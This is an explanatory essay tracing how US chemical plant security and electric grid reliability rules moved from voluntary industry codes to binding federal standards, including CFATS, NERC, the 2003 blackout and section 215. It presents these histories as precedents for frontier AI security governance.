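# How US Chemical Plants and the Electric Grid Moved from Voluntary to Mandatory Security Rules, and What That Suggests for Frontier AI

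## What changed in each sector, and what makes a security rule voluntary?

In the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001, two American industries that had written their own security or reliability rules came under federal ones. The main chemical trade association adopted a security code for its members in June 2002. Five years later, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program began regulating the plants the government judged most dangerous. Electric utilities had for decades followed guidelines from an industry council, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), until enforceable standards replaced them, first for reliability in 2007 and then for cybersecurity in 2008. The grid's standards are still in force, but Congress let the chemical program's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, and had still not renewed it three years later, according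 to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

The two histories now serve as precedents in the debate over security rules for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. By 2025, several of those companies had published security commitments that were not legally binding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, examines what stronger rules might look like, and its case studies include both CFATS and the grid's cybersecurity standards. Its method of breaking a security regime into parts is also useful well outside AI.

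### Where the danger sits

Most sites that hold dangerous chemicals do not make them. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 140 toxic and flammable chemicals and requires any site holding more than a set amount of one to plan against an accidental release. About 15,000 sites fell under that rule in 2003, according to *Homeland Security* (2003), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO). Chemical manufacturing accounted for only 18 percent of the industrial processes covered. Farm suppliers and makers of fertilizer and pesticides accounted for 31 percent, water and wastewater works for 18, energy companies for 15, and food plants and refrigerated warehouses for 11. An EPA official told GAO that users of chemicals, not makers, held the largest quantities of the most dangerous substances. A rule for chemical manufacturers therefore covers much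 less than a rule for chemical hazards would. Members of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the association behind the 2002 code, ran about 1,000 of the 15,000 sites, or 7 percent.

The EPA rule requires each site to estimate how far a toxic cloud could spread in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. The estimate was more than one million people at 123 sites, between 100,000 and one million at about 600, and between 10,000 and 100,000 at about 2,300. At the rest, roughly four sites in five, it was below 10,000.

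These figures overstate the danger in that they count everyone who lives within reach of the cloud, far more people than the likely casualties, and ignore safety features that might limit a release. But EPA's method also assumes that only one vessel or pipe empties, and GAO pointed out that attackers could breach several at once and cause something worse than the official worst case. No one had data on what a successful attack would do.

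CFATS later used a different test, based on a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest". Facilities holding more than set amounts of these chemicals filled out an online survey, which the government used to decide which facilities were high-risk. When the program lapsed, there were 3,200 high-risk facilities, and more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of one, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, an archived page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program for the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, gives the same 89 million figure for 2025. EPA drew up its list with accidents in mind and CFATS with attacks in mind, so a site can be on one list and not the other, and the 3,200 are not simply the worst fifth of the 15,000.

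The electric grid is dangerous in another way, because one company's failure can spread to other companies. The bulk power system consists of the large generators, the high-voltage transmission lines and the control systems needed to run them, but not the local lines that bring power to houses. Four separate networks cover most of North America, one each in the east, the west, Texas and Québec. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, calls each network "essentially one large machine".

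Within each network, generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it. When a transmission line fails, its load shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If those are already heavily loaded, the extra current heats them and they sag, sometimes into trees, or automatic relays switch them off to protect them, and the load shifts again. Generators then disconnect to prevent damage. In August 2003, such a sequence began in Ohio and cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Utilities had joined their networks because big power plants make cheaper electricity but need more customers than a single territory may have, and because a utility that loses a generator can draw on its neighbors. These connections also let failures spread from one utility to another.

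Mitch and colleagues describe two separate reasons for having a security regime. The grid has weak links, so a company that underinvests endangers the rest. Chemical plants can do catastrophic harm to outsiders, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. This difference probably affects how well an industry can police itself. A utility has a direct interest in whether a neighboring utility trims its trees, and for decades NERC relied on what FERC staff call "reciprocity, peer alignment, and the mutual self-interest of all involved". Chemical companies depend on one another mostly through the industry's reputation, which looks like a weaker tie. Still, industry officials told GAO that if some facilities failed to act, the public might lose faith in everyone's voluntary efforts.

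### What "voluntary" covers

A voluntary rule is one that no law requires a company to follow, even if its industry strongly expects it to. Voluntary rules vary in strength, and guidance is the weakest kind. After 2001, the American Petroleum Institute published security guidelines for oil and gas sites, and the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration did the same for members such as food warehouses. Sites were free to ignore these guidelines.

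Good practice is guidance that professionals are expected to follow. FERC relied on this idea in March 2007, when it approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted and held that utilities should meanwhile follow the other 24 voluntarily, as good utility practice. Nearly all of the 107 were repackaged versions of NERC's old voluntary guidelines. The standards had the same origin and much the same style, so a reader could not have told from the wording which had become law and which were still advice.

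A trade association can go further and make a rule a condition of membership. ACC did this with its Security Code, and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represents mostly small and midsize firms, adopted the same code for its members. Such a rule can feel compulsory to members, but it does not bind companies outside the association.

Some security rules are voluntary to enter and binding afterwards. A cloud provider that wants to sell to federal agencies has to go through a government security program called FedRAMP, and a merchant that takes payment cards has to meet a standard that the card industry's council maintains. Mitch and colleagues observe that with government contracts, the incentive is access to something valuable, and a firm that does not want the contract can stay away.

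Self-certification, a company's own statement that it complies, often comes up in discussions of voluntary rules, but it is a way of checking compliance that can be used with any rule, voluntary or mandatory. Mitch and colleagues list it with audits and spot checks among the tools that binding regimes also use. In either case, its weakness is that nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

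### What a binding rule needs

A mandatory rule needs legal authority, a stated requirement, a way to check compliance and a penalty. These are close to the four elements that Mitch and colleagues found, to some extent, in every regime they examined. Their first element, leadership and institutional capacity, is broader than legal authority because it also includes staff and technical expertise. They found that a regime with one badly built element tended to achieve less compliance.

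A rule's legal authority determines who has to follow it. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, covers every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system in the contiguous United States, including city utilities and federal power agencies that FERC otherwise mostly doesn't regulate. A rule can require a particular method or a particular result. CFATS, the chemical plant program, required results, and each high-risk plant had to meet 18 "risk-based performance standards" through its own security plan. Compliance checks range from self-reports to audits and inspections. The penalty has to make ignoring the rule more expensive than following it. Grid penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, although FERC says on its website that the highest fines typically go to egregious cases, such as violations that lead to cascading blackouts.

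A regime can have strong versions of all these parts and still not be legally mandatory. The payment card standard has requirements, checks and consequences for failure, under a council that the industry set up, but no statute applies it to companies that never agreed to take part. The chemical and electricity industries could not bind such companies on their own either.

On this scale, the Security Code had a clear requirement but little else. It applied only to ACC members, and GAO found that ACC had no way to enforce it. Urgent Action 1200, the cybersecurity standard that NERC put into effect in August 2003, was also a written requirement not backed by law, and utilities certified their own compliance.

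CFATS had all four parts. Facilities assessed their vulnerabilities and submitted security plans, the department reviewed the plans, and inspectors then verified the measures on site, according to *Plant Security Gains Ground* (2014) in *Chemical & Engineering News* (C&EN). The law also provided for fines. But the program was never permanent. For its first seven years, Congress renewed it only through annual spending bills. In December 2014, C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities* reported a longer extension of four years. Since the authority expired in 2023, CISA can no longer demand a security plan, inspect a site or hold a company to the measures in a plan it has already approved.

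The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, NERC's binding rules for the cyber and physical security of the grid, also have all four parts. Their legal basis is more durable because neither section 215 nor FERC's certification of NERC to write the standards has an expiration date.

Voluntary programs can continue alongside binding rules. FERC runs a voluntary program that encourages utilities to go beyond the mandatory baseline, and CISA still offers chemical plants voluntary security resources through ChemLock.

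### Reliability and security

The grid's binding rules began as reliability rules. Reliability means keeping the power on through ordinary trouble such as a storm, a failed generator or a branch on a line, while security means stopping people who want to break the system. FERC treats security as a key aspect of reliability, and the legal basis for mandatory security rules came from a reliability law. Congress passed that law, section 215, to prevent "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures" after a blackout that investigators traced to overgrown trees, poor monitoring tools and badly trained operators. The section defines reliable operation to include withstanding a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", and its definition of a reliability standard covers cybersecurity protection. Neither definition mentions physical attack, but a mandatory standard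 now covers it.

Grid reliability is easier to regulate than cybersecurity. FERC staff observe that running a grid usually involves quantities that operators can readily measure, whereas cybersecurity depends largely on judgment about which defenses to combine. A regulator can check whether a utility has trimmed its trees, but would find it much harder to establish that a control center could withstand a capable intruder, who can look for whatever the standard leaves out. A drop in tree-related outages under the binding rules would therefore be good evidence that the rules improved reliability, but very weak evidence that they protect against attackers.

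Chemical plants have a similar distinction, between safety and security. In 2003 federal law already required the 15,000 sites to prevent and prepare for accidents, but no federal law explicitly required them to protect against deliberate attack, except in the case of drinking water. A 2002 act required community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to terrorism, and about 2,000 of those systems were among the 15,000 sites. Accident rules also give some protection against attackers, since keeping less chlorine on site or installing leak sensors limits the harm from a release, whether accidental or deliberate. But Congress addressed plant security in a separate law, whereas it had used one law for both purposes for the grid, and the accident rules stayed in force when CFATS lapsed in 2023.

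Counting only security rules, the chemical industry had both voluntary and mandatory ones slightly before the grid did. Its voluntary code came a year before the grid's, and CFATS took effect some months before FERC approved the first CIP standards.

| Date | Chemical plants | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | | Blackout affects 30 million people in the northeastern US and Ontario; NERC follows as a voluntary body |
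| June 2002 | ACC adopts its Security Code | |
| August 2003 | | Urgent Action 1200 takes effect; blackout affects about 50 million people |
| August 2005 | | Energy Policy Act adds section 215 |
| 2006 | Congress authorizes federal security rules for high-risk plants | Urgent Action 1200 ends (June); FERC certifies NERC to write and enforce binding standards (July) |
| 2007 | CFATS takes effect | First 83 binding reliability standards take effect (June) |
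| January 2008 | | FERC approves the first CIP standards |
| December 2014 | Congress extends CFATS for four years | |
| July 2023 | Authority for CFATS expires | |

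## Why did grid reliability rules stay voluntary through decades of blackouts?

Utilities began writing common operating rules before the first great blackout. In *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, trace the voluntary system to 1962, when utilities formed an informal body called the North American Power Systems Interconnection Committee and drew up "operating guides" for connected networks. By then, FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, also recognized that utilities sharing a network had to coordinate how they ran it.

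The blackout of November 9, 1965 showed how little coordination there was. New York City lost power for at least eight hours, although utilities in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland had spare generating capacity that might have prevented this. Their power began to flow toward the city automatically, but the connecting lines could not carry that much and switched off. The commission's chief engineer, Stewart Brown, told senators this in 1967, and added that nobody could be sure stronger lines would have prevented the city's blackout.

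The commission concluded that utilities needed stronger connections and more joint planning. But antitrust law might forbid some agreements between companies to pool their power, and it was unclear how far that law applied to utilities. In the 1965–66 Congress, the U.S. Senate held a hearing on S. 3136, a bill that would have let the commission exempt such agreements from antitrust law in appropriate cases.

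### The 1967 bill and the founding of NERC

On June 5, 1967, a fault took out a single Philadelphia Electric Company transmission line. A protective device then disconnected the power plant feeding that line, as designed. The sudden loss of 440 megawatts unbalanced the network, other plants shut down, and about 13 million people in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Maryland lost power. Lee White, the commission's chairman, was due to testify to senators the next day on another bill, but they asked him about the blackout instead. *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (Senate Committee on Commerce, 1967) contains his account.

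The twelve companies in the mid-Atlantic pool had prepared very unevenly for such an event. When generation falls short, a utility can save the rest of the network by cutting off some of its own customers, and automatic relays can do this faster than any operator. Only Jersey Central had relays set to drop a large share of its load (30 percent), and it still lost power along with its neighbors. Two other companies planned to install such relays. White told the senators that relays of this kind had let a system in southern California get through a similar shortage.

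The other companies had no obligation to install the relays. A utility that installs them sacrifices some of its own customers' service to protect everyone's, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. This was a small weak-link problem that was fairly cheap to fix, yet the companies in one of the country's established power pools had not solved it among themselves.

White said the administration's reliability bill, which President Johnson had promised that winter, was nearly ready. He insisted that it was not a rushed response to the blackout, which had only moved the date up by a few days. The commission sent a draft on June 8, and it became S. 1934, the Electric Power Reliability Act of 1967. According to NERC, the bill would have created a council on power coordination. In July the commission also published a three-volume report on the 1965 blackout with 34 recommendations.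 In *Prevention of power failures*, Friedlander (1968) expected the industry's reactions to the report to vary and sampled the views of three investor-owned utilities.

The Senate Committee on Commerce opened hearings on S. 1934 and three related bills in August 1967. It was still taking testimony on April 26 and 29, 1968 (*Electric Power Reliability Part 3*, 1968). On June 1, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which later replaced "National" with "North American" in its name. Congress never passed S. 1934.

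NERC credits the failed bill with stimulating the industry to create the council. The commission also contributed by recommending, in 1967 and 1968, a council of representatives from the regional coordinating groups that would exchange information and review and help resolve matters that crossed regional lines. None of those tasks required the power to give orders. The industry could therefore give the commission roughly the body it had recommended while keeping control of the rules, which probably made it harder to argue that a statute was still necessary.

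Regional groups operated below the national council. One of them, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, covered both sides of the US-Canada border and wrote criteria, guides and procedures for the area affected by the 1965 blackout, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2*.

### How peer pressure worked

According to First and Faugust, in NERC's early years its member organizations submitted their own criteria, which NERC used to develop voluntary criteria. Compliance depended on peer pressure and on each utility's interest in its neighbors' reliability.

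That interest existed in every period, but the economics of the industry before the 1990s made it much easier to act on. A typical utility had a monopoly in its territory, and regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a return. If it trimmed more trees or kept more generators in reserve, it could usually pass the expense on to its customers, who had no other supplier. Even FERC, which had no direct authority over reliability before 2005, could help indirectly. As an example, FERC staff say it allowed utilities to recover what they spent on particular reliability measures.

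Neighboring utilities also did not compete with each other, so an engineer could tell a counterpart across the state line about a weak relay or a near miss without helping a rival. Utilities had reason to keep their neighbors' trust, because connected companies lend each other power in emergencies and can therefore keep fewer generators idle. White recalled a California newspaper headline about the loss of a generating unit of roughly 400 megawatts, nearly the same amount that set off the mid-Atlantic blackout. No customers had lost service, because neighboring systems made up the difference.

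Peer pressure had limits even under these conditions. Most of the mid-Atlantic companies had still not bought relays, though they could probably have recovered the cost. NERC's own engineers had doubts about how firm the rules should be. At its first meeting, in 1980, NERC's Engineering Committee discussed whether to write NERC-wide criteria as rules or let the regions adopt them by consensus.

### The blackouts of 1977 and 1996

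Grid reliability rules stayed voluntary after New York City lost power again on July 13 and 14, 1977. This blackout was essentially the failure of one company, Consolidated Edison, and FERC published a study of it in June 1978. Because it was confined to one utility's territory, it made a weaker case for a national law than the 1965 blackout had. New York State already regulated Consolidated Edison, and a rule binding every utility in the country would have been a broad answer to a local failure.

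The two western blackouts of 1996 were different because they cascaded across company and state lines, the kind of failure NERC existed to prevent. They cut off about two million customers on July 2 and about 7.5 million on August 10, across many states. By then, the industry was already changing in a way that weakened the voluntary system.

During the 1990s, federal policy opened the wholesale power market to competition. Transmission owners had to carry other companies' electricity, and independent generators and power traders entered a business that had consisted mostly of monopolies. Spending on reliability now put a company at a disadvantage, because its competitors benefited from the same stable network whether or not they had paid for it. Companies that had once told their neighbors freely about their weaknesses now had a reason to share less, since those neighbors might be competitors.

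Competition also made impartiality a problem. When a line is overloaded, someone has to order a reduction in the power flowing across it, and a seller can lose a sale as a result. If the company giving the order also sells power, the seller will suspect it of favoring itself. NERC's voluntary rules had come from the utilities that owned the lines, so the newcomers had little reason to trust them.

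### Two expert panels reach the same answer

In January 1997, five months after the August blackout, a task force of the Energy Department's advisory board began work on reliability. It was asked what had to change "in the context of a more competitive industry". In an interim report that July, it recommended that Congress clarify FERC's authority over a self-regulating reliability organization and expand FERC's jurisdiction to the whole bulk power system for reliability purposes. The final report, in September 1998, contained 28 recommendations developed by a group representing all the major segments of the industry. Fifteen dealt with turning NERC from a body that depended on voluntary cooperation into one that could regulate its members.

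NERC set up its own panel in August 1997, and it reported that December. The panel argued that competition and open access to transmission lines required a new organization with the "technical competence, unquestioned impartiality, authority, and respect of market participants" to set and enforce standards. According to First and Faugust, the panel wanted this organization to have:

- authority to set reliability standards, measure compliance and enforce them;
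- a governing structure independent of the companies it regulated;
- oversight and approval by the relevant government agencies;
- a self-regulatory form, to keep technical expertise in the system while ensuring impartiality.

The model came from the securities industry, where stock exchanges and brokers' associations write rules for their members and punish violations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. NERC would write and enforce rules for the grid under FERC's supervision. Utilities would keep writing the technical standards, a task FERC had little experience with, but would no longer be free to ignore them.

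The two panels overlapped in time and drew on the same industry, so their findings were not independent. Their agreement still shows how far opinion had moved, since the organization that had made a federal reliability law seem unnecessary in 1968 was asking for one thirty years later.

### The draft law that Congress did not pass

NERC then led the drafting of a bill, but agreement came slowly. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* described a September meeting that sent draft legislation "back to the drawing board". It quoted an industry representative who called reliability "a self-correcting issue", reasoning that if the industry neglected it, something would go wrong and someone would then fix it. He then asked whether his colleagues wanted the government to do the fixing. Even reluctant companies conceded that transforming NERC would probably require either a federal law or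 a transfer of oversight to an agency such as FERC.

The hardest disputes were over how much authority to give regional organizations and how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government. NERC, the Energy Department and the companies merged the competing drafts, and NERC's board approved a consensus text on February 1, 1999. Its supporters, many of which had opposing interests in the new power market, included the associations of investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives, independent power suppliers and large industrial customers, along with the Canadian Electricity Association and the energy trader Enron.

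The Clinton administration largely adopted the text in S. 1047, Senator Craig Thomas used a version in S. 516, and Representatives Steve Largent and Ed Markey used one in H.R. 2050. Congress passed none of these bills or the similar ones that followed in the early 2000s. First and Faugust describe the main bills as restructuring bills, which would also have settled much larger questions about competition in electricity. A reliability section with broad support was therefore tied to proposals that its supporters disagreed about. That is probably a large part of why it failed, although disputes over state authority would also have hindered a separate reliability bill.

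With no law in sight, NERC reformed what it could by its own vote. In the spring of 2001, it replaced a board of 47, which included transmission owners, with an independent board of ten. *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* (Thomas, 2001) reported that NERC's decision to become a "self-appointed" setter of standards alarmed parts of the industry. Some companies that might accept a standard setter under federal supervision were uneasy about one that answered to no public authority. NERC also still had no legal power to penalize a utility that broke the rules.

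### Did large blackouts become rarer?

If the voluntary rules were steadily improving the grid, large blackouts should have become less frequent as the rules matured, especially since utilities were also acquiring much better monitoring and control equipment. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) tested whether they had, using NERC's disturbance records from 1984 to 2006. They combined multiple reports of the same event, which reduced 933 reports to 856 events, and removed events that had not interrupted service or had no recorded size. They counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand or 50,000 customers.

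They also scaled each blackout to the population and electricity demand of 2000, so a 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts. The scaling puts more early blackouts above the threshold and some recent ones below it, which makes a decline easier to find.

Hines and his coauthors found no decline in blackouts. The median year had 11.5 blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers before 1998 and 23.5 after. Much of that rise was among the smaller of these blackouts, which utilities may have begun to report more often. The researchers therefore looked separately at blackouts of 300 megawatts or more, leaving out those caused by hurricanes, tropical storms, ice storms, earthquakes and tornadoes. In this narrower group, they could not conclude that blackouts were becoming more frequent, but they could reject the hypothesis that blackouts were becoming rarer.

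The records have gaps. Reporting to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, and most of 1998 is missing, so the authors dropped that year from the test. But large blackouts are hard to hide, and the Energy Department separately required utilities to report them. The authors compared the two sets of records for 2000 to 2006 and found that NERC's lacked only 19 of the department's 148 events of 300 megawatts or more. Of those 19, 16 were storms that seem to have damaged only one utility's local lines.

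The flat trend is weak evidence about whether the rules worked. The data start 16 years after NERC's founding, so they cannot show whether the early criteria helped, and there was no comparable grid without such rules. The data also run three years past the 2003 blackout. The rules may have achieved little, or they may have offset the strain of heavier use of the network. But the study is evidence against the claim that voluntary cooperation was making large blackouts steadily less common.

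The distribution of blackout sizes also helps explain why people on both sides could misread the record. Blackout sizes follow a power law, meaning extreme events are far more common than a bell curve or an exponential distribution would suggest. For blackouts above about 1,000 megawatts, the estimated exponent is 1.2, so blackouts ten times larger are only about 16 times rarer. A few enormous events therefore account for much of the total harm, and they arrive irregularly. Neither twenty quiet years nor a single disaster shows whether the rules work. The 1965 blackout affected about 15 percent of Americans, nearly as large a share as the roughly 17 percent affected in 2003.

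### Weighing the explanations

Industry resistance explains the voluntary rules of the 1960s better than those of the 1990s. NERC's founding let utilities respond to the 1967 bill without accepting new federal authority, and the reluctance that Public Utilities Fortnightly reported three decades later shows that their preference for avoiding it lasted. But from February 1999, most of the organized industry was on record in favor of enforceable rules, so opposition from utilities as a whole cannot explain why Congress took six more years to act.

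Throughout these decades, the belief that the system worked helped keep the rules voluntary. In 1967, on the morning after 13 million people lost power, White called American reliability "already excellent" and better than any other nation's. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003) judged that the voluntary system had "worked reasonably well for 37 years" before it failed, a period that includes the blackouts of 1977 and 1996. Most large blackouts ended within about a day, and memories of them faded before Congress could agree on a complicated bill.

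Divided jurisdiction complicated any bill. Private companies generated about 85 percent of the country's power in 1967, according to White. The rest came from cooperatives, cities and federal agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, most of which the commission did not ordinarily regulate. Leaving them out of a reliability law would have left weak points in the network, but including them meant extending federal power over public bodies used to running themselves. States also had their own authority to protect. By 1999, the national associations of city utilities and cooperatives had endorsed NERC's text, so the public utilities' independence was no longer a decisive obstacle. The balance between state and federal power was still in dispute.

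The Canadian border probably shaped the law more than it delayed it. An American statute could not bind a utility in Ontario or Québec, where the provinces oversee reliability, but a voluntary council could include both countries without a treaty. The 1999 proposal kept that advantage by assigning rule-writing to a private organization that Canadian authorities could recognize separately. Canada's utility association supported the proposal, and the text Congress enacted in 2005, after the 2003 blackout, was almost word for word the one NERC's board had approved in 1999.

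## Why did the 2003 blackout end the voluntary system?

By August 2003, the industry's draft law for enforceable grid rules was more than four years old, and Congress had still not passed it. The blackout that month gave the law's supporters evidence they had lacked, because investigators could name the companies that had broken NERC's rules and show how those failures let a local problem in Ohio spread across eight states and Ontario.

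### The afternoon of August 14

The day after the blackout, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered a joint investigation. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the system was still within its limits at 3:05 p.m. and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. It was an ordinary hot afternoon in northern Ohio, although the Cleveland area was short of local generation after a large unit shut down at 1:31 p.m.

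Two control rooms should have noticed trouble early. One belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, and the other to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored a much wider area of the grid and was supposed to warn utilities of danger.

At about 12:15, MISO's software for estimating the condition of the grid produced a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the program's automatic five-minute cycle to fix the error, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. By the time MISO discovered this at about 2:40, another line had hit a tree in southern Ohio. The software still listed that line as working, so it failed again. The software was not fully back in service until 4:04.

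FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 2:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed at 2:41, the system moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen.

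FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 2:32, a neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called to report that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Other callers offered similar clues over the next hour. The computer staff learned of the alarm failure at 3:42, when an operator told them, and by then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines.

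| Line | Time it failed | Load, as share of emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 3:05 p.m. | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| Hanna-Juniper | 3:32 p.m. | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| Star-South Canton | 3:41 p.m. | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| Sammis-Star | 4:06 p.m. | About 120% | Relay reacted to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

The first three lines to fail were all operating within their ratings. They failed because trees had grown too tall. When the second line failed, a FirstEnergy tree crew was clearing vegetation three spans away.

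Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 3:39 the smaller lines around Akron began to fail too. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout by cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron who were using about 1,500 megawatts, though by 3:46 it may have been too late. FirstEnergy, like most of the mid-Atlantic utilities in 1967, had no automatic equipment to do this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

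The loss of Sammis-Star closed the main path for power from eastern Ohio into the north of the state. Power surged onto lines in neighboring areas, where relays also responded to overloads as though they were short circuits. The cascade sped up just before 4:09, and by the time it ended about three minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

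### Seven violations and a missing rule

A NERC team working on the investigation found seven violations of NERC's operating policies:

- FirstEnergy committed four. It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, did not warn its neighbors, did not use its analysis tools and did not give its operators adequate monitoring equipment.
- MISO committed two, by failing to alert other coordinators and by relying on data that was not current.
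- MISO and PJM, the coordinator for a neighboring region, shared the last. They had no joint procedure for handling a problem near their common boundary.

NERC could not fine any of them. Even a company that failed a NERC audit had no obligation to fix what the auditors found.

The task force believed that if the companies had followed the existing rules, the Ohio disturbance either would not have grown into a blackout or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. This was the best argument for making the rules binding. NERC had been asking for enforcement powers since the 1990s, so it had an interest in showing that companies had ignored its rules. But the task force also criticized NERC at length, which makes it harder to dismiss the findings as biased in NERC's favor.

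Those criticisms complicate the argument for enforcement. Some of the rules were so vague that companies could read them differently. The rule that applied to MISO and PJM was so unspecific that investigators could not identify the exact violation. NERC also had no standard for clearing trees or for setting line limits. FirstEnergy's emergency limit on the power that the Sammis-Star line could carry was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and American Electric Power were using 1,076.

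FirstEnergy cleared its trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. A consultant's study for the investigation found that the company's practices were about average, and that average practice needed significant improvement. A law that only made NERC's 2003 rules binding might have pushed FirstEnergy's operators to act sooner after the first line failed, but those rules set no minimum distance between trees and lines, so enforcement would have helped much less without better rules.

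The blackout also showed that binding rules in one place cannot make up for a weak utility elsewhere on a shared network. NERC's policies had been mandatory and enforceable in Ontario since May 2002, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of its standards. The province still lost power because the failure began in Ohio, where the same policies were voluntary.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that NERC had many of its faults because it was not structurally independent of the industry, had no power to enforce its rules, and had its members vote on the standards. The task force wrote that any weakness in those standards reflected at least as much on the companies that had drafted and approved them. It told the two governments that "first and foremost" they should make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also wanted a new way of funding NERC and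 its regional councils so that they would not depend on the companies they oversaw, according to a press release reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*.

Some people at the task force's public meetings blamed competition instead. They argued that power traders were using the lines to move more electricity over longer distances than the lines were designed for. The task force had ruled out heavy flows across the region as a direct cause of the blackout because the system was secure at 3:05, but it recommended an independent study of competition and reliability.

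The choice of explanation mattered politically because treating competition as the main problem would have reopened the fight over restructuring that had helped sink the earlier bills. If the main problem was instead that companies had broken unenforceable rules, Congress could make the rules enforceable, a change most of the industry already supported.

### Another two years in Congress

First and Faugust credit the blackout with creating the political momentum that finally got the law passed. Congress still did not act until almost two years after the blackout and 16 months after the task force's final report.

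The reliability section had become part of a broad energy bill. In August 2004, Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout* reported that the bill had stalled in the Senate over an unrelated provision, which would have protected the makers of a fuel additive that pollutes groundwater from some lawsuits. Democrats wanted to pass the reliability section separately, but Republicans did not, because they feared that the rest of the bill would lose support without it.

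The section's popularity therefore helped delay it, much as with the restructuring bills of 1999. The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005, nearly two years after the blackout, and added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

### Working without a law

In the meantime, NERC and FERC used the powers they had. In February 2004, NERC directed FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM to correct specific failings by June 30. FirstEnergy, for example, had to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. NERC also began auditing all the major system operators over three years and publishing the results, so a company with a bad audit now faced public embarrassment, though still no fine.

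FERC issued a reliability policy on April 14, 2004, nine days after the task force's final report, according to *Power Blackout*, FERC's dated list of its responses. The larger job was to rewrite the rules. NERC's existing policies mixed requirements with advice, and many included no way to measure compliance, so a regulator would have struggled to prove that a company had broken them.

On November 12, 2004, NERC finished translating its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, which it called Version 0. Its board adopted them on February 8, 2005, and they took effect on April 1. They were still voluntary, but having them written before the law passed probably saved a good deal of time afterward.

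FERC also gave Version 0 some legal weight. The standard terms on which transmission owners had to carry other companies' power already called for "good utility practice". The day after NERC's board adopted Version 0, FERC affirmed that good utility practice included complying with the new standards, as FMLink's *FERC requires compliance with new reliability standards* (2005) reported. But this probably did not cover many of the city utilities and federal power agencies that FERC did not ordinarily regulate, and NERC still described compliance as voluntary.

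### How section 215 works

Section 215 splits the work between a private organization and a federal regulator. It allows FERC to certify one Electric Reliability Organization to write and enforce standards (US Code, govinfo, *Title 16—Conservation*). The organization must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but must give them fair representation in choosing its directors. It funds itself by allocating charges among end users of electricity. Congress specified that it is not a government agency.

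Either FERC or an outside party can start work on a standard. As FERC describes the process, a NERC committee appoints a team of technical experts, who write a draft in open meetings. The draft then goes to a vote of ten groups representing interests such as generators, transmission operators and large industrial customers. Household customers can comment but not vote. If a supermajority approves the draft, it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

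FERC can approve a standard if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. That limit reflects the old worry that companies might write reliability rules to suit themselves.

If FERC rejects a standard, it must send it back to NERC and cannot rewrite it, so the industry keeps control of the wording. But FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject, so the industry cannot avoid regulation on a topic by declining to write a standard for it.

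Revising standards can be slow. When FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, it asked NERC to revise 56 of them, according to the law firm Troutman. FERC approved two of those 56 revisions in July 2008, 16 months later. But the approved standards stayed in force while NERC worked on the changes, so companies still had rules during the delay, though imperfect ones.

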